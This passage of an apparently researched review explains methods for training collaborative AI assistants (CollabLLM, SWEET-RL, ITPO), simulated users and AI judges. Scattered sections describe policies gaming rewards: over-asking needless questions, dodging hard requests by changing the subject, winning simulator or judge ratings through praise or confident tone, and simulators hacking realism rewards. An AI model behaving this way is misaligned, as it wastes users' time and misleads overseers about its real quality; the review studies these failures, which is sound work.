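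A careful judge could refuse to reward a pointless question. The rubric that Wu and colleagues published gives the top mark to an assistant that, among other things, "asks all relevant questions" and a low mark to one that asks few, but it doesn't describe an assistant that asks nothing because nothing is unclear.

### What the training changed

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a simulated user. They also tested the untrained model with a prompt telling it to ask questions and be proactive. The CollabLLM figures below are for the version that practised with DPO on new conversations as it trained:

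| | Untrained | Prompted | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Mathematics: correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The researchers summarise this as 18.5% better task performance and 46.3% more interactivity than the best baseline. The task figure averages relative gains of 5%, 18% and 32%. The 32% gain, in mathematics, is a rise of four percentage points. The interactivity gains are larger, but part of the training reward also came from an AI judge of interactivity, so they mainly show that the model learned to do what training rewarded. The trained model also wrote less, averaging 2,370 tokens per mathematics conversation, down from 3,400.

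The comparison of different look-aheads is better evidence for the central idea. On document editing, Wu and colleagues trained models with rewards based on the immediate reply alone, then with rewards that looked one, two or three turns ahead. One of the immediate rewards used the same three-part formula with no look-ahead. The models that looked ahead wrote better documents with fewer tokens, so the improvement came from the simulated future turns and not only from the choice of terms in the formula. Looking further ahead generally helped but took more computation, and the researchers settled on two turns. In the NLTK case, the formula without look-ahead only slightly favoured the question, while looking two or three turns ahead favoured it strongly.

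The same formula can do harm in other settings. *CollabSciReM* (Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer, 2026) used the CollabLLM reward to retrain models on simulated scientific conversations. With Llama-3.1-8B, answers to expert-level science questions shrank from 1,644 tokens to 479, and accuracy rose from 22.6% to 30.0%, but the shorter replies left out methodological detail and justification. *CollabSciReM* then added reward terms for justification, logic and novelty, and an AI judge preferred the result in 65.3% of comparisons between replies of similar length. But on a test of solving problems over several turns, this version succeeded 36.9% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the CollabLLM reward and 47.1% for the untrained model.

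### The study with people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges with a randomly assigned assistant, which was either the untrained model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. People rated the interaction every three turns, then rated the document and the whole experience from 1 to 10.

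Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The 17.6% appears to be a difference in percentage points, since 56.9% of people rated their CollabLLM document "very good", against 39.3% with the untrained model.

*CollabLLM*, a summary from Microsoft, where several of the researchers work, instead compares the method with the best alternative. CollabLLM scored 0.12 points higher for document quality and 0.14 higher for the interaction, and saved 129 seconds. But each of the three assistants had only about 67 participants. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.12 would take about 1,100 people per assistant, even if ratings had a standard deviation of just 1 point. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that CollabLLM beats an untrained model than that training beats a good prompt.

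People's comments are more informative about how the assistants' behavior differed. One person complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Its ratings also fell as conversations went on, while the other two assistants' ratings rose. One CollabLLM user praised the model for asking about things they had never thought of, but another complained that it had asked for information they had already given.

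### Questions nobody needed

That complaint fits a test on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents, goes home and has dinner with them. The question "Where did they go when they left?" is ambiguous, because it could mean when the family left the zoo or when the grandparents left the child. A good assistant should ask about such questions and answer the clear ones directly. Wu and colleagues took the model they had trained on coding and gave it this test without further training:

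| | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.44% | 95.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 16.26% | 90.40% |
| CollabLLM | 52.84% | 72.32% |

The habit of asking carried over to a new kind of task, but the model also asked for clarification on about 28% of the clear questions, up from about 10% before training. Wu and colleagues report an improvement from 53% to 63% in how often the model correctly chose whether to ask. That figure gives ambiguous and clear questions equal weight, but most real requests may be clear. If fewer than about a third of the questions are ambiguous, the trained model makes the right choice less often than the untrained one.

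*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that the share is 22% in this dataset. At that share, the untrained model would choose correctly 74% of the time and CollabLLM 68%, if both mistakes are counted as equally bad. But a needless question may take ten seconds and a wrong guess may waste an hour, so the extra questions could still be worth it for some tasks.

Rewarding only task success doesn't solve the problem. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents trained this way gradually got worse at involving the user. Without a specific reward for asking well, agents also tended to "spam low-quality queries" instead of asking about what was holding up the work. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) likewise found that models learn what to ask from training more readily than when to stop asking.

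*LHAW* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of excessive questioning: repeated questions, questions about something the task already states, and sets of three or more questions that bring too little improvement for their number. A judge can recognise the first two from the transcript alone, but recognising the third requires knowing how much the answers helped.

### Paying for the answer instead of the question

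One remedy is to reward a question according to what the user's reply contributes. In *Ask to Be Sure*, Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this for film recommendations by asking a model several times for its top recommendations and using entropy to measure how much the lists varied. If eight films are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If the user's answer narrows them to two, the entropy falls to 1 bit, and the question's reward is the 2-bit reduction.

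This score can differ sharply from a judge's rating. For one request for a comedy, a CollabLLM-style judge rated two replies 0.9 and 0.8 for interactivity, but the first reduced entropy by 1.728 bits and the second by 0.733. Bai and colleagues then trained models on each kind of reward. In one set of simulated conversations, the model trained with the CollabLLM reward found the film the user wanted 30.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best entropy version. In another set, the rates were 26.6% and 27.9%, a difference within the variation between runs.

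The entropy reward doesn't require knowing the right film, but it rewards confidence rather than correctness. A policy could earn it by steering every user towards the same popular comedy.

Li and colleagues avoid this by using the correct answer. After the user replies to a question, a fixed copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is with the reply and without it. The question earns

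0.3 × [ log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it) ]

If the user's reply raises the probability of a correct answer from 20% to 60%, the question earns a reward of about 0.33. In one example, the user wants a figure from a company's accounts, but the table covers both 2018 and 2019. "Could you provide more context?" earns little because it only makes the user repeat the request. "Which period are you asking about?" earns more because it gets the year, which leads to the correct figure. The copy of the policy that estimates the value of questions has to stay fixed, since a policy that scores its own questions changes the reward as it learns. In an experiment where the policy did score its own questions, performance fell sharply.

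This reward teaches the policy how to ask, but has no effect on attempts in which it never asks. Li and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query. Failing to ask about one costs 0.3, and so does asking about a clear one. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about financial tables:

| Reward | Answer quality | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
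|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without the score for the reply | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |

The F1 score measures answer quality here by how well the answer's words match those of the correct answer. The full reward produces the best answers, but the model still asks a clarifying question on about a quarter of the clear queries, despite a direct penalty for doing so. Only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so about six in ten of the model's questions would be unnecessary.

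A simpler approach is to limit the number of questions. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained a coding model with a budget for the average number of questions per problem. The penalty for each question rises while the average is over budget and falls while it is under. They count individual questions instead of messages, so packing five questions into one message doesn't lower the penalty.

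The untrained model asked 0.86 questions per problem and passed 69.0% of the tests. In two training runs with a budget of 0.75, the model passed about 75% and 76% of the tests while asking fewer questions. A budget of 0.5 roughly halved the questions without significantly changing the results, and budgets of 0.25 or less made the results worse. Raising the budget above 1 didn't improve the results further.

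So fewer questions can go with better work, at least when training also improves the questions. The budget doesn't account for all of the improvement, because models with budgets too large to constrain them improved too. They had also become better at writing code. The benchmark that Rajput and Vogelstein used, HumanEvalComm, contains only problems that are ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, so the model never faced a clear request that called for no questions.

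### A critic with the solution in hand

CollabLLM has to simulate several future conversations for every reply it scores. An alternative is to train a *critic*, a second model that scores the policy's actions during training, to identify a useful message immediately. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2025) trains such a critic by giving it information that the policy doesn't get.

ColBench is a benchmark with two kinds of collaborative tasks. In the programming tasks, the policy receives a short description of a Python function that leaves out many details. A simulated partner has the reference code and answers questions about it in words, but doesn't write code. The policy and partner have up to ten rounds. The policy gets a reward of 1 if its final function passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. In the design tasks, the policy writes a web page and the partner describes how it differs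 from a reference page.

GPT-4o solved 16.2% of the programming tasks when it had to answer immediately and 40.4% when it could ask its partner questions. o1-mini, a model trained to reason, solved 13.1% and 30.3%, so its strength in mathematics and code didn't make it the better collaborator. Researchers still use the programming half of the benchmark, and *InfoPO* (2026), for example, reports both the share of tests passed and the share of tasks solved completely.

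SWEET-RL gives the reference solution to the critic and hides it from the policy. Suppose the reference code skips any record with a missing date. The critic can then give a high score to the question "What should happen if a date is missing?" before the partner answers it. The policy has to learn to ask such questions without seeing the code.

The critic is itself a language model. Its score for a message of L tokens is

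A = (1/L) · Σ log( π_c(token) / π₀(token) )

where π_c is the probability that the critic gives each token and π₀ the probability from its untrained version. Both take the conversation and the reference solution as input. Nobody labels individual messages. Zhou and colleagues take two past conversations about the same task, one with a better result, and train the critic so that the scores in the better conversation add up to more. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to whole conversations. The policy then writes 16 possible messages at each turn, the critic ranks them, and DPO makes the higher-ranked ones more likely.

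| Llama-3.1-8B, programming tasks | Solved completely |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22.4% |
| Imitating its successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

The method depends on giving the critic the hidden solution. A critic without it did worse than comparing whole conversations with no critic, but a small model trained using a critic that had it equalled GPT-4o on these tasks. When Zhou and colleagues didn't divide the score by the length of the message, the policy wrote shorter and shorter replies and solved only 3.6% of the tasks. The critic also needs enough data, and with 3,000 training examples SWEET-RL did worse than DPO on whole conversations.

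Access to the solution isn't enough, however. Zhou and colleagues gave the solution to an ordinary AI judge of the same size and asked it to choose the best message at each turn. The judge helped only a little, because the length and format of messages often distracted it from whether they would help with the task.

### Dividing up the final score

*Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ITPO, a method that infers the credit for each turn from the final scores of many conversations, without using a critic that has access to the solution.

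It trains a copy of the policy to predict whether a conversation will end well. As in SWEET-RL, each token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained copy gives that token and the probability a fixed model gives it. Training adjusts the copy so that conversations with good outcomes get high total scores. If messages that settle an ambiguity early tend to appear in successful conversations, their tokens will end up with high scores.

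Scores for single tokens jump about during training, so Wang and colleagues add them up within each turn. These totals settle much sooner. The normalised version of ITPO then divides the final score R between the turns:

credit for turn k = R · e^(s_k/η) / Σ e^(s_j/η)

where s_k is the total for turn k and η controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. Suppose a conversation has three turns with totals of 2, 1 and 0, a final score of 0.8, and η = 1. The turns receive 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. With a very small η, the first turn would get nearly everything, and with a very large one, each would get 0.27.

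Wang and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter policy and simulated users. In these runs, the algorithm compared each conversation with others that began from the same request:

| How turns share the final score | Maths tutoring: correct | Writing: BLEU | Medical advice: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn gets all of it | 29.1% | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random split | 30.0% | 37.8 | 63.2 |
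| Split by an AI judge | 28.9% | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Normalised ITPO | 32.5% | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Normalised ITPO came first on all three tasks. In mathematics, even splitting the score randomly among turns beat both the AI judge and the method that gives every turn the full score. With GRPO, normalised ITPO's lead over the AI judge nearly disappeared in mathematics (31.1% against 30.6%) and writing (42.8 against 42.5), but remained large for medical advice. The headline improvement of 34.4% in mathematics is in a score that also penalises length, and much of it comes from shorter replies.

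Three experts marked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations to test whether the credit made sense to people. Normalised ITPO agreed with 48 of their 64 choices, where random guessing would match about 16. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched 58, so a strong AI judge assigned credit more like the experts did, but calling one throughout training would be slow and expensive. The judge in the training comparison was a much smaller model, so the experiment doesn't show that ITPO would beat a strong one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, nevertheless describes ITPO as competitive with trained turn-level critics while using a fraction of the computation.

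If a conversation's final score is 0, the normalised formula gives every turn 0, including an excellent question whose answer the policy later didn't use. The method can learn the value of such questions only from conversations that went better.

### What each method has to know

The published results don't show which method is best, because the researchers used different tasks, models and simulated users. The methods also depend on different information:

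| Method | Source of credit for a turn | What training needs |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | Average score of sampled futures | A reference solution, an AI judge, and a partner who can restart from any message |
| SWEET-RL | A critic's score | Past conversations with known results, and a reference solution for the critic |
| ITPO | A learned share of the final result | A final score for each of many conversations |

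CollabLLM's need for a conversation partner is the hardest to meet, because nobody can copy or reset a real person. The method therefore depends on a simulator and on how closely it resembles the people who will use the model. SWEET-RL can learn from past conversations, but it needs a finished solution to each task. Companies have large stores of finished code, but in the job application example, the solution is the letter the writer is still trying to work out. A reference solution can also be too narrow. Wu and colleagues measured success in writing by overlap with one published article, so a different and better article could score badly.

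ITPO requires the least in principle, since the final score could come from any source. In the experiments, though, it came from a reference, which was an original article, the answer to a maths problem, or a known diagnosis. A developer could replace these with the writer's own rating at the end of the conversation, but ITPO would only divide that rating among the turns, not correct it. If the writer gives a 9 because the model praised the draft, and praise often precedes high ratings, ITPO will learn to give the praise most of the credit.

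## Can simulated users stand in for real people during training?

CollabLLM, SWEET-RL and ITPO all trained their models on conversations in which another language model played the user. Developers can copy and reset a simulated user, and a half-trained policy can give it terrible advice without hurting anyone. But if the simulator behaves differently from people, training may only make the model better at collaborating with the simulator.

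### How to build a simulated user

The simplest simulator is an ordinary chatbot with instructions to play a person. It gets a goal that the policy can't see, such as "get help with a personal statement", and sometimes a persona, such as an impatient user who wants short answers. At each turn it reads the conversation so far and writes the user's next message.

Chatbots make odd users, because their training has taught them to be thorough, clear and agreeable. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, therefore trained a model on the other side of the conversation. They used about 344,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each. Their model, UserLM, learned to predict

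P( next user message | goal, conversation so far )

and to produce a special end marker at the point where the real person had stopped writing. The goal has to be vague. If it contains every detail, the simulator just repeats it, and if there is no goal, researchers can't steer the simulator towards a task. GPT-4o also wrote each summary after reading the whole conversation, so a person who changed their mind halfway may look in the summary like someone who had one plan all along.

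For training to transfer to people, a simulator has to reproduce what makes them difficult to help. They leave things unsaid, lose patience, make mistakes, change their minds and walk away. Naous and colleagues tested some of this:

| | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the conversation where the real user did (F1, out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests something else | 71% | 95% |
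| Remains a user when the assistant asks it for the answer | 39% | 94% |
| Adds demands that were not in the goal | 1% | 44% |

Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o, as the assistant, solve maths and programming problems with each simulated user. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic. It may be, but a simulator that explains the task badly also lowers the score, and UserLM passed on only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. People leave things out too, and only a test with people on the same problems could show which simulator behaves more like them.

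### The lesson from Overcooked

Researchers training game-playing agents ran into this problem before chatbots were common. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents to play Overcooked with copies of themselves. The agents did very well together and much worse with a model of human play. In one kitchen with two pots, they had learned to use only the top pot. When the partner filled the other pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one.

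Carroll and colleagues addressed this by having an agent practise with an imitation of a person. For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between people. They trained one human model on half of the games, as a practice partner, and another on the rest, for testing. Then 60 people each played in five kitchens with one kind of agent. Those whose agent had practised with the human model scored significantly higher than those whose agent had practised with copies of itself (p = 0.01) or in a small population of agents (p < 0.01). The agent that had practised with the human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

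The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the rigid agents, which the human model couldn't do. The researchers also left out 41 games, many of them because the player seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the lead over self-trained agents just missed significance (p = 0.06).

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replied that practice partners need to be varied more than they need to imitate people. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved every agent before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. The researchers then trained a final agent with all 96 and had 114 people play 20 one-minute rounds with different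 agents. People delivered more soup with this agent than with any other, including one trained with a human model (p < 0.001), and they preferred it as a partner.

When Strouse and colleagues left out the weak partners and trained the agent only with the finished versions, its deliveries with a model of human play fell from 10.6 per game to 4.7. The agent trained with all 96 partners also used both pots about as evenly as people did, although it had never seen a person play.

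Training with varied simulated partners can work better than training with a partner modeled on a small amount of human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen layout and used half of them to build the practice partner, so there was little data to model people from. An agent can also score well and still cooperate poorly. One trained with varied partners ignored 98% of people's offers in the ring-shaped kitchen that Biswas and colleagues studied.

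The method is hard to apply to conversation. An untrained cook behaves somewhat like a beginner, wandering about and getting in the way, but an untrained language model produces random text, which is nothing like a tired person typing "no, shorter". Strouse and colleagues also warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large population, and that their method requires a known reward.

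### Four simulators and 283 people

The most direct test with language models is by Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulated user. All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- The first received a goal and instructions to play a person.
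- The second did the same, but each conversation opened with a real person's first message.
- The third also received a randomly chosen persona.
- The fourth was fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat, as UserLM was.

Conversations lasted up to five turns. Two AI judges with access to the user's hidden goal then scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the average score was the reward.

Suh and colleagues evaluated every assistant on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests with a checklist for each. They also recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two assistants side by side, picked one and continued from it.

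| Simulator used in training | WildBench: checklist items met | WildBench: wins against the untrained assistant | People: wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | – |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In tests with people, training an assistant on the plain role-play simulator made no detectable difference. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one, and it beat the one trained on the role-play simulator in 57.3% of choices, plus or minus about four points.

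WildBench probably overstates the benefit of the fine-tuned simulator, because the benchmark's requests come from the same collection that the simulator learned from. The study with people doesn't have this problem, and its effect is smaller but still clear. But it included only the crudest of the three role-play simulators, so nobody knows whether people would notice the difference between an assistant trained with personas and one trained on the fine-tuned simulator.

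A role-play simulator can be useful for training. CollabLLM was trained with one, and people preferred it to the model without that training. Its reward also depended on how the finished work compared with a reference solution, which may have made up for an unrealistic simulated user.

The choice of simulator mattered most on tasks with no answer key. On WildBench, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator met a larger share of checklist items than the one trained on the plain role-play simulator, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mostly on solving the problem and much less on handling the user.

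### Does a more realistic simulator train a better assistant?

In this experiment, simulated users could mostly stand in for real people. Each step meant to make role-play more realistic improved the assistant on WildBench. As fine-tuned simulators grew from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, they predicted real users' messages better, and the assistants trained with them met more checklist items (60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%). Using a newer and larger model for role-play brought no significant gain. A more capable chatbot writes more fluent messages, but the simulated users were already fluent enough.

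There is no agreed way to measure how realistic simulated users are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline and shop customers. The people and the simulators played the customer with the same agent and the same 165 tasks. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o, one of the simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

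Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100 of how closely simulated users match real ones. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. UserLM, which was fine-tuned on WildChat, scored 62.0, while GPT-4o scored 71.2 with simple role-play. UserLM sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

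Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, reached a different ranking. They had a model describe how the user behaved in thousands of real and simulated conversations, grouped similar descriptions, and measured how far the two distributions differed, with zero meaning a perfect match. On writing tasks, two sets of real users differed from each other by 0.020, while UserLM differed from real users by 0.411 and the best prompted model by 0.466. UserLM had an unfair advantage because its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

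Both rankings can be right, because a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about orders and refunds, while UserLM was trained on ordinary chats with a one-line goal. A simulator may therefore substitute reasonably well for someone who wants help with a letter but poorly for someone returning a lamp. Developers would need to check it for each kind of work.

In a later experiment, the choice of simulator mattered much less. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained an even smaller assistant, which met 28.8% of WildBench checklist items before training. With an AI judge providing the reward, it reached 39.8% after practice with a prompted simulator and 40.6% with a fine-tuned one. That gap of 0.8 points compares with 4.9 points in the matching comparison by Suh and colleagues. Both kinds of conversation began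 with a real first message. The later experiment also used smaller simulators and included no test with people, so it weakens the case for fine-tuned simulators without overturning it.

Its main novelty was a simulator that also rates each reply from 1 to 5 before answering it. Using these ratings as the reward gave the best result, 41.4%, and cut the computation by more than half because no separate judge was needed. In conversations that people had also rated, the simulator's ratings correlated with theirs at about 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a prompted simulator of the same size. That correlation is still low enough that a policy could earn high ratings from the simulator with replies that annoy real people.

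### What a policy learns from a patient partner

A policy doesn't have to detect that its partner is artificial in order to exploit it. Some habits raise the reward only because the simulator tolerates them. Suppose each clarifying question improves the result, but one real user in ten gives up every time the policy asks another. These numbers are illustrative:

| Questions before the first draft | Good result, user never leaves | Good result, 10% leave at each question |
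|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 63% |
| 2 | 80% | 65% |
| 3 | 85% | 62% |
| 4 | 87% | 57% |

Training with a simulated user who never loses patience pushes the policy towards asking four questions, and its score rises to 87%. With real people it would succeed 57% of the time, less often than if it had asked one question, and no one could tell this from the training record.

A policy could also exploit simulated users who agree too easily. In the tests by Naous, Laban and colleagues, the assistant said it didn't know an answer and proposed another topic, and GPT-4o, playing the user, did not stick to its original question 29% of the time. A policy could learn to change the subject whenever a request is hard. Judges who see the hidden goal, as in the experiment by Suh and colleagues, should catch this, but a reward based on the simulated user's satisfaction may miss it, especially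 since simulated users give generous ratings. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 overestimated the overall quality of conversations by 18% of the rating scale.

If a simulator volunteers everything at the start, the policy never needs to learn how to draw information out. A simulated partner can also be too competent. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained from the start with a good human model often never learned to cook properly, because the model earned the points for them. The researchers had to begin with self-play and bring in the human model gradually.

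Suh and colleagues looked for this kind of overfitting by pairing each assistant with simulators it hadn't practised with. Judges scored the conversations out of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The assistant trained with the role-play user gained 20 points when tested with that user, but only 12 with the fine-tuned simulator. With people, it had no measurable advantage over the untrained assistant. A developer who tested it only with the role-play user would have missed this and reported a large improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had never trained with the role-play user, but did as well with it as the assistant that had.

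### Are varied simulators and occasional human trials enough?

Defenders of simulation could respond to these problems by training agents with many different simulators and periodically checking the results with people. The Overcooked results and *MIMESIS* (2026) both support training with different simulators. In one *MIMESIS* test, agents trained with a learned simulator did better with all nine simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulator, averaging 29.5 instead of 26.1. But the nine test users were also models, and they may share the same blind spots.

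Mehri and colleagues found that many simulators resemble one another. The 24 they tested tended to miss the same kinds of behaviour. On coding tasks, which they examined more closely for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model rarely produced terse messages or blunt orders, and it invented greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. Combining simulators does not remove a bias they share. Adding GPT-5.4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the difference from real users on coding from 0.246 to only 0.226, while two sets of real users differ by 0.028. Combining two similar models gave a worse match than using the better one alone.

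Instructions to behave differently can also backfire. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on what they had learned about real customers. It brought some behaviours closer to people's, but the simulator's overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Descriptions of individual users may work better. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) trains a model to write these descriptions and reports that simulators using them better preserve the variety of a real population.

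That variety matters because an average can hide which users a simulator represents. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent succeeded half the time overall with simulated customers. With real American customers, it succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A policy trained on those simulated customers would get little practice with the people it already serves worst.

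Human trials would catch a failure as large as the one Suh and colleagues found, but they are much less useful for catching small ones. Each comparison in that study took at least 90 people and 450 choices to estimate the result to within about four points. Getting within one point would take 16 times as many, or about 1,400 people for each pair of assistants, and a developer may want to compare dozens of versions.

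Trials are more useful if their data are also used to retrain the simulator. As a policy changes, it leads users into situations that the original recordings don't cover, so Carroll and colleagues proposed collecting new games between people and the current agent and retraining the human model on them. None of these studies has yet done this with a language model. Rewarding a simulator for seeming human can also lead it to hack that reward, a problem that *OdysSim* (2026) monitored while training a model of human behaviour.

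Paid trials also measure impatience poorly. Suh and colleagues required at least five turns, and the customers in the two τ-bench studies were role-playing. A participant who must finish a blog post to get paid will answer a fourth clarifying question that would have made a real customer leave. Recordings from a working product show when people leave, but not why.

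## Can an AI judge score social quality reliably enough to train on?

Developers who train a policy with simulated users still have to score the conversations. People are too slow for this, so developers usually use an AI judge, a language model that grades a reply or a whole conversation. CollabLLM's reward, for example, included an AI judge's score for interactivity. More recent projects use judges to grade subtler qualities, such as whether a reply was tactful or whether a relationship improved. These grades can agree closely with people's on ordinary conversations, but they are much less reliable after a policy has trained for a long time to score well on them.

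### Scores, checklists and comparisons

The simplest verdict is an absolute score. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a method in which the judge reads a single response and rates it from 1 to 10, and the rating becomes the reward. If the judge's output contains no valid rating, the program records a 5. Many competent answers get a 7 or an 8, and *ArenaRL* (2026) points out that scores for similarly good candidates are noisy and can hide real differences. The group-relative method then magnifies the noise, as it does with questionnaire ratings of 8, 8, 8 and 9.

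A *rubric* is a list of criteria that the judge marks as passed or failed, and the reward is often the share passed. *EvoRS* (2026) assigns rubrics of this kind to explicit requirements, and comparisons between two answers to subtle differences in writing or role-play. For the job application letter, a rubric can check whether the letter mentions the writer's current job, but whether it still sounds like the writer is easier to judge by comparing two versions.

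*MatrixReward* (2026) uses a judge that compares two answers on one quality at a time and is told to ignore length and formatting unless that quality concerns them. A tie gives each answer half a point. Because a judge may favour whichever answer it sees first, the program can also show it the pair in both orders and average the two verdicts. A judge that always picked the first answer would then give each answer half a point, so its bias would favour neither.

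To train on comparisons, a developer has to turn them back into numbers. *ArenaRL* ranks the N answers in a group from 0, the best, to N − 1, and sets

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

Four answers, ranked from best to worst, get scores of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which become advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These advantages are the same whether the best answer is far ahead of the others or barely ahead, and even if all four are worse than the answers the policy wrote a week earlier.

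### Matches against fixed opponents

*Tournament Style RL*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids that last problem by keeping the opponents fixed. The method is meant for tasks such as telling a joke or giving supportive advice. Before training, the researchers collect a small set of reference answers of varying quality and rank them. During training, the judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the answer's score is the share of these comparisons it wins.

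A reply that beats seven of ten references scores 0.7. If the judge gets one comparison wrong, the score moves by only 0.1, whereas an error in a single absolute rating carries through to the score in full. Because the references never change, 0.7 also means the same thing at the end of training as at the beginning.

On four subjective tasks and with two different models, the method produced clearly better results than existing approaches. People also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons. Their preference matters more, because a policy trained on a judge's verdicts should score well with that judge.

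Fixed references reduce random error but not consistent bias. A judge that favours a confident tone will favour it in all ten matches, so a confident but mediocre reply may win every one. The policy also can't learn any more from these comparisons once it beats every reference, because all its answers then score 1.

Comparison also works better for single replies to the same request than for conversations. Two half-hour conversations soon diverge because the partner says different things in each, so the judge may end up comparing the partners rather than the AI's replies.

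### Scoring every turn of a conversation

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed attempt to reward social skill over a whole conversation, uses checklists instead. It builds on Sotopia, a collection of role-played scenarios in which each character pursues a private goal by talking. The earlier Sotopia-RL (2025) trained models on these scenarios with GRPO and a reward model that scored single utterances. *SocialRL* objects that scoring single utterances misses how an early remark affects how the conversation ends.

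They measure the ending in two ways. *Goal achievement* is 1 if an AI judge finds clear evidence in the dialogue that the character reached the goal, and 0 otherwise. Polite words such as "That sounds nice" don't count as evidence. *Relationship change* is the judge's estimate, from −1 to +1, of how much more or less the other character likes the policy's character than at the start.

During training, a second model also scores every turn on six dimensions: progress towards the goal, choice of tactics, sensitivity to the other person, consistency with the character, coherence, and the quality of the turn as conversation. For each dimension it writes two to four yes-or-no criteria that fit the scene at that moment, then marks the reply against them. The turn's score is

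turn score = Σ wᵢ · (share of criteria passed on dimension i)

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The policy receives 0.3 times this score after each turn, and the final turn adds the score for the outcome.

The weights change as the conversation goes on. They emphasise coherence, character and rapport in early turns, and the goal and tactics in middle turns. In late turns, they balance a clean ending with the relationship. The scoring model sets the weights for each turn and can give no dimension more than half the total. Under a simpler schedule that the researchers set by hand, a blunt reply that passes every criterion except those for sensitivity scores 0.70 early in the conversation and 0.90 near the end.

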